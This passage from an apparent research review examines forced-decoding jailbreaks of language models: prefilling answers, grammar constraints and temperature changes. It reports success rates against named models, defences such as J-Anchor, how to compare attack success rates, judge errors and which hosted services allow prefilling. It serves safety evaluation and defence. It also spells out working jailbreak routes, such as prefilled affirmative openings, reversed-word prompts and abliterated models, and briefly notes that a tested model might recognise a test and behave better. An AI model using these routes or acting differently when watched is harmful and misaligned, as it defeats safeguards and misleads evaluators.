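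With a 500-token prefill, Gemma-2-9B refused 79% to 94% of the time using the rethinking version and at least 99.7% of the time using the probe version. Rethinking also raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95% at that length. The probe version also reduced the average success rate of four well-known prompt attacks, including GCG and AutoDAN, from above 50% against the original Gemma-2-9B to 2%.

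Training against prefills did not reliably weaken prompt attacks. AutoDAN succeeded on 92% of requests to the original Gemma-2-9B and 94% of requests to the version with Qi and colleagues' training, even though the trained version recovered from prefills much better. Coalson and Hong tried similar training on five models. The average success rate of their six prompt attacks fell from 10.9% to 2.2% for Llama3-8B, but only from 47.5% to 39.6% for Gemma2-9B. One attack, which presents the request's words in reverse order, worked 82% of the time on Gemma2-9B both before and after training. Qi and colleagues' training did weaken GCG on Llama-2, but that result can't be assumed to hold for other models.

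The probe version probably works against both kinds of attack because it examines the accumulated text, regardless of how the attacker produced it. The defence doesn't change the weights, and in the probe version separate software stops the answer, so the model never writes a refusal. A pass therefore shows that the deployed system has a high refusal rate, rather than the model alone. Without that software, the same model refuses about 1% of the time or less after a long prefill.

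J-Anchor, a later defence by Yang and colleagues, also works while the model is running. It measures the model's refusal and harmfulness signals just before the answer begins, so the prefill can't have affected them. If these signals suggest a risky request, J-Anchor keeps the refusal signal from dropping too far during the prefill and afterwards. In November 2026 Yang and colleagues compared it with both versions of Any-Depth Alignment on newer models. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on StrongREJECT after a short fixed prefill and after 500 tokens, and the percentage of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused.

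| Model and defence | Harmful, short prefill | Harmful, 500 tokens | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 65.2 | 90.4 | 7.6 |
| with rethinking | 1.0 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| with probe | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| with J-Anchor | 1.0 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, none | 82.7 | 92.3 | 12.0 |
| with rethinking | 0.0 | 0.3 | 37.6 |
| with probe | 4.8 | 8.9 | 60.4 |
| with J-Anchor | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
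| Qwen3.5-4B, none | 77.3 | 91.7 | 6.0 |
| with rethinking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.0 |
| with probe | 0.0 | 1.3 | 40.8 |
| with J-Anchor | 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.4 |

Any-Depth Alignment still protected well against prefills when Yang and colleagues tested it, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.0% to 40.8% on Qwen3.5-4B. Zhang and colleagues had reported that the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless requests in the same test set with Gemma-2-9B. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues counted only answers that their own checks flagged, while Yang and colleagues counted every refusal, including the model's usual ones. That can't explain the rise on Qwen3.5-4B. The probe's accuracy may depend on the model, or on how carefully someone sets it up, and Yang and colleagues were running a competitor's method.

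With J-Anchor, 11.5% of answers from a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, were still harmful after 500 tokens. On Gemma-4-E4B, pushing the model's internal state in random directions worked almost as well as restoring the refusal signal, reducing harmful answers to 0.3%. The low figure for that model may therefore mean only that the interference disrupted the harmful answer, not that the model recovered its ability to refuse.

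### Should a model have to resist forced decoding?

Struppek and colleagues argue that developers, especially those who release weights, should make defences against prefilling an urgent priority. People who run a model on their own computers can switch off any filters, so whatever protection remains has to be inside the model. Prefilling also takes very little code and worked on every model in the study. CodeShield's design similarly assumes that a developer can't control how other people will run a downloaded model.

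The opposing argument is that someone who can write the first words of an answer on their own computer can also change the weights, so making a model resist prefilling only leads them to use a different method. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no alignment method can guarantee safety when end users control the model, since an adversary can modify it or disable the checks. They write that their defence is most realistic where an operator runs the model, but they don't say that developers may ignore forced decoding.

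Zhang and colleagues trained a prefill-resistant Gemma-2-9B for just 50 steps on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and its refusal rate after a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. Because the training data was harmless, a user could undo the protection by accident. For popular models, nobody needs to do the training, because abliterated copies are available to download. Struppek and colleagues used an abliterated Gemma 3 to write most of their prefills. An attacker who copies their method already has a model that answers harmful requests, so prefilling another model helps only if that model is more capable.

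Supporters of the requirement can reply that some models are harder to tamper with than others. Coalson and Hong identified and disabled neurons that mattered for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. In three of four original models, this raised attack success to at least 85% while reducing accuracy on harmless tasks by less than 8%. In the versions trained with their method, attack success didn't pass 85% until accuracy had fallen by about 19%. An attacker could still break those models, but they would be less useful afterwards. Blocking prefills is worth more if tampering is also difficult, and *INSEP* (2026), a defence against abliteration, addresses both. Its training pairs harmful requests with 86 different affirmative openings, and its evaluation uses prefills that the training did not include.

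The value of resistance to prefilling depends on how well an attacker's alternatives work, which varies among open-weight models. In Struppek and colleagues' comparison, prefilling usually gave better answers than abliteration for GPT-OSS-120B, but worse ones for Qwen3-Next. Blocking prefills would therefore have left an attacker with worse answers from GPT-OSS-120B but made little difference for Qwen3-Next.

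The retraining argument doesn't apply to hosted services that let customers supply a prefill or a grammar. CodeSpear worked on GPT-5 through such an interface, without access to the weights. There is a strong case for requiring these services to protect against such attacks. The company can train the model to resist them, or it can instead filter the model's output or withdraw the feature.

A developer about to release weights has none of those alternatives, and as long as tampering remains this easy, no kind of refusal will protect the model for long against a determined owner. In that case, the most important property is the absence of harmful knowledge, though an owner with the right data can still teach the model that knowledge.

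## When can the success rates of the two methods be compared?

Success rates can mislead when one method gets more attempts per request than the other. Suppose a developer gets harmful answers to 90% of requests by prompting a model and to 60% by forcing the opening of its answer. If the developer prompted the model several hundred times per request but forced an opening only once, the model may still be far easier to break by forcing.

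In January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argued that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They use the analogy of a drug trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the standard one. These rates wouldn't show that the new drug is better if doctors had followed the first group for two years and the second for three.

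A success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, and Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing such estimates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the underlying probabilities. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure its own probability. A larger sample reduces random error but does not ensure that either condition is met.

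Attack success rates are hard to compare partly because, despite the name, they measure the share of requests that get a harmful answer at least once, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. If a tester tries each of ten requests 100 times and gets one harmful answer to each, the success rate is 100% even though 99% of the attempts failed.

### One answer against 392

The main case in the paper compares a form of forced decoding with a form of prompting. In 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues attacked Llama-2-13B-Chat by changing only its sampling settings, such as the temperature, and called the method generation exploitation. Changing the temperature is a kind of reweighting, because it alters the relative odds of tokens without changing the request. They reported success rates of 0.89 for generation exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, which searches for an adversarial suffix.

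For generation exploitation, Huang and colleagues tried 49 combinations of settings and sampled eight answers with each, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model selected the most promising answer, and the judge evaluated only that one. When Chouldechova and colleagues ran similar experiments, using the judge to select the answer raised the success rate only modestly, so they treat the 0.89 as any-of-K success with K = 392. For GCG, Huang and colleagues optimised a suffix for 500 steps and then generated a single answer, so the 0.31 is one-shot success.

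A request with only a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two success rates can't show which method is more effective. For a closer comparison, one could test 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces as it runs and count a request as a success if any of them worked.

To measure the effect of the settings alone, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each of the original 100 requests under every combination of settings. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, higher than any in the original study. On the 13-billion-parameter model, one-shot success stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while any-of-49 success rose with temperature. One-shot success rose more clearly on the 7-billion-parameter version, so the settings alone have some effect on that model.

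Raising the temperature can increase the any-of-49 success rate without changing the one-shot rate. Suppose that at a low temperature a model complies with 20 out of 100 requests every time and refuses the other 80 every time. One-shot and any-of-49 success are then both 20%. At a higher temperature, the model complies with the first 20 requests in 80% of attempts and with the other 80 in 5%. One-shot success is still 20%, but any-of-49 success is about 94%.

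Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others. Over many attempts, even a small chance per attempt makes at least one success likely. The average one-shot rate is therefore not enough to calculate an any-of-K rate, which also depends on how the successes are spread across the requests.

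Giving a jailbreak more attempts than the plain request can also make the jailbreak look more effective by comparison. Chu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models with about 50 attempts per request, and compared them with a single attempt at the plain request. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the plain requests scored 0.31 and the best jailbreak scored 0.88, while most of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to this model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0 and reached 0.83. The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, but repetition alone clearly accounts for much of the jailbreaks' apparent gains.

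The 0.83 has a weakness too, because some of the 160 "harmful" requests are harmless. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that complying would be a clear violation for one, borderline for seven and clearly acceptable for two. A model that answers an acceptable request hasn't failed a safety test, whichever method the tester used.

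### The toy example over many attempts

Toy model A gives a harmful answer 0.6% of the time when a tester only asks and 60% of the time when the tester forces a compliant opening. If attempts are independent and every request has the same chance of success under a given method, the any-of-K rate, which is the chance that at least one of K attempts produces a harmful answer, is 1 − 0.994^K for asking and 1 − 0.4^K for forcing.

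| Attempts per request | Asking | Forcing one opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 5 | 3% | 99% |
| 115 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 392 | just over 90% | almost 100% |

Prompting looked more dangerous than forced decoding, with a success rate of 90% against 60%, because those figures allow 392 attempts at prompting and only one at forcing. When both methods get the same number of attempts, forcing always has the higher success rate, by a factor of 100 with one attempt, 33 with five, and 2 with 115. All of these comparisons are fair, and they describe attackers willing to make different numbers of attempts.

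Struppek and colleagues compared 115 different prefills with the same plain request made 115 times. The number of attempts matched, but only the prefills varied, so the comparison shows how much prefilling adds to asking again. To find out whether prefilling beats prompting, a tester would need 115 different prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest one easy way to get them, which is to make a small random change to the request before each attempt.

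The two success rates must also use the same rule for choosing among attempts. If three prefills each work on a different one of three requests, any-of-3 success is 100%, but the best single prefill succeeds on only a third of the requests. Comparing the 100% with the success rate of a single jailbreak prompt applied to every request would be misleading.

Reporting only the best of several strategies also overstates its success rate, because the top score is partly luck. If 23 strategies all had a true success rate of 50% and a tester tried each on 100 requests, the best would typically score about 60%. A tester can remove this bias by choosing the best strategy on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another. Prompt searches need the same precaution, and LINT's comparison with prompt attacks shows that the description "a single round" can leave out a great deal of selection.

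### Judges that err in different ways

Even when everything else matches, the judge can create a difference between two methods. Let $\alpha$ be the true probability of a harmful answer. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. For one-shot success, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

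$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

A judge's errors can make two equally unsafe systems appear to differ, and the same arithmetic applies to two methods on one model. Suppose that prompting and forced decoding each produce a harmful answer half the time, and that the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each method. If it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones from prompting, the measured rate is 46%. If it flags 90% and 30% of those from forced decoding, the measured rate is 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, even though its overall accuracy is the same for both methods.

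Judges are likely to make different errors on forced answers than on prompted ones. After a compliant opening, a model may stay cooperative in tone without supplying anything useful, and a judge could mistake the tone for help. The model may also supply something harmful and then apologise, and a judge that looks for apologies will miss the harm. A judge that sees the prefill may attribute the tester's words to the model, while one that doesn't may have to read a text that starts mid-sentence. When a grammar constrains the output, the model may write code that looks malicious but doesn't run.

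Prompts also cause errors. Chouldechova and colleagues note that gibberish suffixes can confuse a model into inventing an answer, which commonly used judges then count as a success. Both methods are subject to errors, and there is no reason to expect these to cancel out.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two widely used judges on about 5.3 million answers from 25 models and ten attacks, including prefilling. The success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and up to 24 for some models. Without human labels, the researchers couldn't tell which judge was right, but at least one is wrong wherever they disagree. When the gap differs between attacks, the choice of judge can also change which attack appears stronger.

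Beyer and colleagues describe a case where the judge affected the conclusion. Guan and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. According to an automated judge, o1 handled about 87.5% of them safely and Claude about 79%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. When people checked the answers, the figures were 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily explain. Guan and colleagues also had results from larger internal datasets, so their overall finding didn't depend on this comparison.

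*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels for 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four automated judges were only slightly more accurate than chance, and their accuracy varied with the model and the attack. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations of a request had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

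The near-chance accuracy probably understates how well a judge would do on everything a model writes, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged. These answers are harder to judge than the full set, which includes those the other judge had classed as safe. The researchers expected people to agree with most of those safe verdicts. None of the five attacks set any part of the answer in advance, so the study doesn't show how large the errors are after a prefill.

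False positives matter much more when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose that a model never gives a harmful answer, but a judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, independently each time. The measured success rate is then 1% for a single attempt, 69% for at least one success in 115 attempts, and 98% for at least one in 392. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers check apparent successes by hand, particularly for attacks that make many attempts.

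The matched baseline of Struppek and colleagues offers some reassurance that judges rarely flag harmless answers. For two of their models, only 0.6% of requests got an answer judged harmful in any of 115 plain attempts. Even if all of these were judging errors, the pair of judges wrongly flagged only about one answer in 20,000. But most of the answers were presumably plain refusals, and the judges may err more often on the text that follows a prefill. Requiring two judges to agree doesn't rule this out, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which the judges were nearly unanimous and often wrong.

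A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the example above, this correction turns both 46% and 60% back into 50%. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of answers from each method, including some that the judge did not flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't restore the harmful answers that the judge missed. For the forced answers in the example, precision is 75%, so the corrected rate is 45% instead of the true 50%.

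### What has to match

A comparison between asking and forcing has to match the following things.

| What to match | How to do it |
|---|---|
| Requests | Use the same requests for both methods, and check that complying with them would be harmful |
| Attempts | Generate the same number of answers per request |
| Selection rule | Count any success for both methods, or compare the best single prompt with the best single prefill |
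| Judge | Use the same judge and measure its errors separately for each method |
| Access | Test the same model with the same settings, system prompt and filters |
| Computing cost | Count the cost of searching for a prompt or an opening as well as the cost of the answers |

Testing both methods on the same requests matters partly because the usual sets are small. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from 42% to 58%. Two methods tested on separate sets of 150 would need to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With a shared set, the tester can examine the requests where only one method succeeded, and usually needs less data to detect a difference. Rates for different subjects are even harder to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one set of requests may be like a beginner's test and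 another like a graduate exam, so a higher rate for one subject may only mean that its requests were easier.

Matching access includes matching details that are easy to overlook. Llama-2 starts every answer with an invisible token that represents a space. When Beyer and colleagues left this token out of GCG's target opening, the attack's any-of-K success rate fell from 91% to 63%. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG's success rate was 77% in their reference set-up, 85% with a different chat template and 47% without the system prompt. They warn that such details matter especially for attacks that force a specific sequence of tokens. A tester who gets them right for only one of prompts and prefills could create a gap between the two success rates that is larger than many published gaps.

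The two methods often cannot be matched on both number of attempts and compute. Beyer and colleagues estimate that optimising one GCG suffix takes 256,000 forward passes through the model plus 500 backward passes. Generating an answer takes one forward pass per token, so generation exploitation's 392 answers, at 500 tokens each, take 196,000 forward passes, somewhat less compute than the single GCG suffix. The comparison is only approximate because forward passes vary in how much compute they need, but Huang and colleagues' result looks less unfair to GCG if compute is what limits the attacker.

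Which budget to match depends on the threat model. Someone who runs an open-weight model pays mainly for computing and can generate thousands of answers unobserved. A customer of a hosted service may care more about the number of answers, since the company could notice hundreds of nearly identical requests. Beyer and colleagues suggest fixing either the budget or the success rate. With the second option, the tester measures how much computing or how many answers each method takes per success. To get one harmful answer from toy model A, a tester needs about 167 answers on average by asking and 1.7 by forcing the opening. The 167 already includes the answers generated before a compliant opening appears, which prefilling makes unnecessary.

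Some conclusions hold even when the two methods' tests don't match perfectly. If one method succeeds more often, needs fewer attempts and costs less, a tester can call it the stronger attack without deciding how to weigh those advantages. A single confirmed example shows that a failure is possible, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests with that aim from their argument.

Beyer and colleagues also present the case against demanding more rigour. Large sets of requests take a lot of resources, and a small set is enough to detect a big effect. Automated judges are flawed, but they are improving, and no other method works at scale. Machine learning has often progressed despite poor measurements. These are good reasons to publish rough results, but they don't make a small difference between two badly matched success rates meaningful.

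### How much evidence a success provides

A well-matched comparison can show which method succeeds more often, but that method may be the worse test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) argues that the value of a test depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe models. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Its statistics are elementary, as it acknowledges, and its success rates are illustrative. However, the argument is easy to check because it applies the standard rule for updating a belief.

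Let $q_1$ be the probability that a test produces harm from an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from a safe one. The evidence in bits is

$$\text{success: } \log_2 \frac{q_1}{q_0} \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \log_2 \frac{1 - q_0}{1 - q_1}$$

A success is evidence that the model is unsafe, and a failure is evidence that it is safe. The evidence is measured in bits, each of which doubles the odds in that direction. Kaur focuses on failures, and the expression for successes follows from the same rule. The first, second and fourth rows below use rates from the paper, and the third applies the formulas to a test that succeeds on almost everything.

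| Success on unsafe models | Success on safe models | Evidence from a success | Evidence from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.2 bits | 3.2 bits |
| 90% | 85% | 0.08 bits | 0.6 bits |
| 99% | 95% | 0.06 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1 bit | 0.0007 bits |

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then runs the test in the third row. A success raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 51%. A failure lowers it to 17%. The test succeeds on 99% of unsafe models but also on 95% of safe ones, so only its rare failures are very informative.

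The last row resembles a plain request for something that models seldom provide, and it reverses the pattern. One harmful answer doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while a refusal provides almost no evidence. Even 520 refusals in a row would provide only 0.38 bits. If the two rates were ten times higher, at 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 refusals would provide 3.8 bits. Kaur therefore doesn't dismiss ordinary benchmarks, which can provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

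Prefilling with a large set of openings is close to the case in the third row, because Struppek and colleagues found that it nearly always worked on most models, including some that largely resisted plain requests. If "safe" means that a model usually refuses when people ask it for harmful content, another success with this method is almost no evidence about whether a new model is safe. A failure would be surprising and worth investigating, although the cause might be a badly written prefill.

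The evidence is much stronger if "safe" means that a model can recover after a harmful opening and the tester uses a less forceful test. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output 56.1% of the time after a 20-token prefill, and the version with extra training did so 3.4% of the time. If a tester had one of these two models and didn't know which, a single harmful answer would provide 4.0 bits of evidence that it was the original, while a single harmless answer would provide 1.1 bits of evidence that it was the version with extra training.

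Repeating the test and recording a success if any attempt succeeds would lose most of this information. If every attempt were independent and had those same chances of success, at least one of 115 attempts would succeed almost 100% of the time on the original and 98% of the time on the retrained version. A success would then provide about 0.03 bits of evidence about which version was tested. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the loss would probably be smaller, but any-of-K scoring with a large K brings the scores of very different models closer together.

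None of this undermines the main claim of Struppek and colleagues, that people who control a model's decoding can get harmful content from it. That claim is about what a model can produce, which Kaur treats separately. If a procedure appears to get harmful content from an incapable model only 1% of the time, a success can provide up to 6.6 bits of evidence that the tested model is capable, no matter how many other models also fail the test. The tester still has to check that the content came from the model, not the prefill.

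To use the formulas, a tester has to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur argues that an attacker who sends 100 messages and adapts each to the last reply has run one trial, because the messages are not independent. Variants of the same prefill are not fully independent either. If similar prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 29% as many independent prompts.

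The tester also needs to estimate both $q_1$ and $q_0$. To estimate $q_1$, the tester can attack a model known to be unsafe, although this overstates the value of the test if the target recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a safe model. An upper limit on $q_0$ is enough for a cautious estimate, so the tester can use the most resistant model available, provided that a safe model would resist at least as well.

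## How should an evaluation classify and report each test?

Researchers have proposed several schemes for classifying attacks on language models. A reworded prompt is easy to place in most of them, but prefilling, grammars and retrieved documents fall into different categories or none, because each scheme uses a different criterion.

### What existing classifications sort by

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* sorts jailbreaks by what the attacker changes. Rewriting a prompt changes the input, fine-tuning on harmful data changes the model, and manipulating decoding changes the output. The paper classifies its own grammar attack as an output attack. Retrieved documents would presumably count as input, since the model reads them, but that would group a customer's own words with a web page that a stranger has edited.

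Prefilling is harder to classify because it adds text as a prompt does, but to the answer. *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) makes the difficulty clear by treating text generation as a search in which the state is the text so far and each action appends one token. Whoever runs the search can change the starting state by rewriting the prompt, or change how the search selects actions.

An evaluation can classify prefilling by where the fixed tokens fall relative to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, since everything after that marker is part of the answer. Asking whether the tester changed the text or the decoding doesn't settle the classification, because both descriptions fit. For example, fixing the first five tokens of an answer counts both as forcing five actions and as starting a search from the prompt plus those five tokens. The resulting state is the same under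 either description, and so are the probabilities the model computes from it.

A classification should record the tester's purpose separately from the method, because controlling decoding is not in itself an attack. Huang and colleagues, for example, built DeAL to make models safer. On one set of harmful questions, 43% of a model's answers were harmless. A safety instruction in the prompt raised this to 63%, and a search that favoured harmless continuations raised it to 100%. That search also made the model less helpful on another test, but rewarding helpfulness as well fixed this.

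*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the data plane, which is the ordinary exchange of prompts and responses, from the control plane, which consists of formatting constraints on the answer, such as a grammar or a JSON schema. Retrieved documents presumably belong to the data plane because they are part of the text.

Prefilling could belong to either plane. The paper gives a response that starts with "Sure" as an example of the data plane, but doesn't specify whether the model or the tester wrote that word. It classifies an opening forced by a schema as a control-plane attack. The same words could therefore belong to different planes depending on which part of the request contained them. The control plane is also narrower than its name suggests, because its definition covers formatting constraints but not temperature, which also affects generation.

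Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, sort attacks by the defence each one is meant to evade. They assume that a system checks both its input and its output, once for literal wording and once for intent, which makes four checkpoints. They designed 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and ran 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

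Each of these tests was a single prompt sent through ordinary access, so the scheme has no category for prefilling, grammars or retrieval control. It also uses "output attack" to mean a prompt designed to get an answer past an output check, whereas in the scheme that sorts by input, model and output, the term means an intervention in decoding. The checkpoints are a hypothesis, because companies keep their defences private and an outside tester can't confirm which check a successful prompt evaded. Still, this is the only scheme here that sorts tests by which safeguard failed, and a developer needs to know that to fix it.

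### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. It classifies attacks on generative models partly by the attacker's goal, which can be to disrupt a service, make it produce wrong or manipulated output, steal private information, or get around restrictions on its use. Most jailbreaks have the last goal, which the taxonomy calls misuse enablement.

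The taxonomy also lists four capabilities that an attacker may have:

- training data control, the ability to add or alter training examples
- query access, the ability to send requests to the model
- resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the system will read
- model control, the ability to modify the model's parameters

Retrieval control is a form of resource control. Vassilev and colleagues connect resource control with indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions that often harm the user. Not every test with documents involves such an attack. In An and colleagues' study, harmless Wikipedia passages weakened the refusals of several models.

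Query access varies with how much users can control generation and how much information the service returns. Users might be able to set the temperature or add a logit bias, which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens, and the service might return the log probabilities of tokens. Prefilling and user-supplied grammars fit most naturally under query access, as stronger control over generation, but the taxonomy's index of attacks has no entry for either. The taxonomy does mention constrained generation, but as a possible defence.

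Someone who prefills a downloaded model is still hard to classify. They have more than query access, because they run the model themselves, but they haven't used model control as the taxonomy defines it, because they haven't changed its parameters.

In the taxonomy, "prefix injection" means prompting a model to start its answer with an affirmative phrase. It is easy to confuse with prefilling, but the attacker inserts nothing into the answer. The taxonomy classifies suffixes optimised to produce such a start separately, as optimisation-based attacks.

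| Scheme | Prefilling | Grammars | Retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, model or output | Unclear: text added to the output | Output | Input, presumably |
| Data or control plane | Unclear | Control plane | Data plane, presumably |
| Four checkpoints | No place | No place | No place |
| NIST capabilities | Query access, presumably | Query access, presumably | Resource control |

### Who can force tokens outside a laboratory

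Standard software makes it easy for anyone running an open-weight model to write the start of its answer, restrict its tokens and read its probabilities. Hugging Face documents how to have a model continue a partly written answer, and *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* notes that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have built-in grammar constraints.

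The company that hosts a model decides whether users can prefill its responses, and it can change that decision. Anthropic is the clearest example. Its undated guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to skip preambles, enforce formats and keep characters consistent in role-play. In January 2025 the company extended the feature to requests that use tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). In February 2026 it launched Claude Opus 4.6 without support for prefilling. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched in June, don't support it either, and according to the October notes for Claude Haiku 5.5, a prefill can return an error.

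Anthropic's current interface still supports prefilling on some older models. *Create a Message*, the reference page for developers, explains that a model continues directly from the last message if that message has the assistant's role. As of November 2026, the page covers models up to Fable 5.2. Its example asks for the Greek name for the sun, offers three lettered options, and starts the answer with "The best answer is (" so that the model supplies the letter. Prefilling a model that doesn't support it returns an error, so a tester can check any model with one harmless request.

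Anthropic still offers another kind of forced decoding, structured outputs, which make an answer match a JSON schema that the customer supplies. The feature came out of testing on Anthropic's own platform in January 2026. Customers can also reach Claude through other companies, whose controls may differ. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes the same feature for Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, among others. On Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms, it was still in testing in January. For token probabilities, Anthropic's reference page lists neither a "logit bias" nor a "logprobs" setting.

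The evidence on other companies comes from researchers who used their services.

| Date | Model and service | Control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Three OpenAI models | Token probabilities | Available for the top five tokens |
| January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | JSON schema | Available |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Prefilling | Not supported |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Prefilling | Returns an error |
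| June 2026 | GPT-5 through OpenAI, MiniMax-M2.7 through Fireworks AI | Grammar | Available |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Prefilling | Researchers prefilled answers |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Prefilling | Can return an error |

The rows for OpenAI, Fireworks AI, DeepSeek and Google show what those services allowed when researchers tested them, and the companies may have changed their rules since. The 2023 row is too old to be evidence about OpenAI's current models.

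Vassilev and colleagues list restrictions on sampling settings and returned probabilities as possible defences, but note that these restrictions also limit legitimate uses. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, its restrictions rule out several published tests. Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 reject any temperature other than the default, so nobody could repeat on them the 2023 attack that changed only Llama-2's sampling settings. Struppek and colleagues switched off the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, but customers can't do this with Fable 5 or Opus 5.5. Fable 5 also never returns its raw reasoning, so an outside tester can't check whether it contains harmful content that the final answer leaves out.

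Access to retrieved documents depends on the application as well as the model. Anyone who can edit a page that an assistant might read has some control over the retrieved text, but the customer who sets up the assistant can limit that control. Since August 2026, for example, Anthropic's customers have been able to restrict which websites its hosted agents can search or open. A tester who bypasses such a restriction has more access than an outside attacker would.

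### Four facts to record

Each existing scheme covers part of what a reader needs. Together with the experiments on what a tester supplies, these schemes suggest recording four facts about every test: which variable the tester controlled, what access that required, how much of the answer the tester supplied, and which safety property the result is meant to be evidence for.

The possible variables all appear in one expression for the next token:

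$$P'(y_t) \propto w(y_t)\,P_\theta(y_t \mid i, D, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $i$ is the system prompt, $D$ the retrieved documents, $x$ the user's request with any earlier conversation, $y_{<t}$ the answer so far, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $w$ the weight the decoder gives each token. A prompt test changes $x$ or $i$, and retrieval control changes $D$. Prefilling fixes part of $y_{<t}$, a grammar sets some of the weights $w$ to zero, and fine-tuning or abliteration changes $\theta$. Many tests change more than one of these. For example, BLOOM-WILT revises its prompts and reweights the target's tokens, so a tester should list both $x$ and $w$.

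An evaluation should record the access needed to find an attack separately from the access needed to use it. Zou and colleagues needed a model's weights to optimise their suffixes, but anyone who can type into a chat window can use a finished suffix. Most of LINT's interventions, by contrast, require access to the decoder every time. The record should also include the date and the name of the service, because a prefill that worked on one Claude model can return an error on its successor.

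None of the four schemes records how much of the answer the tester supplied. The simplest measure is the number of tokens the tester fixed, with a note on whether they contain any facts. If the service reveals probabilities, the tester can also report the surprisal of those tokens. Surprisal can measure restrictions too. If the permitted tokens have a total probability of $m$ at some step, the restriction contributes $-\log_2 m$ bits at that step. In the customer-service example, forcing a denial contributes about 5.7 bits, while permitting only a question or a denial contributes 2.6. Adding up these amounts over the whole answer makes it easier to compare a grammar with a prefill. If the tester chose the best of several answers, the report should also give the number of answers.

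The claimed property should be one of the seven that earlier tests measured, such as refusing a request across rewordings or returning to refusal after harmful text has begun. Recording it next to the other facts makes mismatches between the claim and the test easy to spot. For example, if a tester fixed the opening of every answer, the result can't support a claim about how often the model starts to comply. If the test needed the model's weights but the claim is about a hosted service, the tester has to explain how a customer could get the same result.

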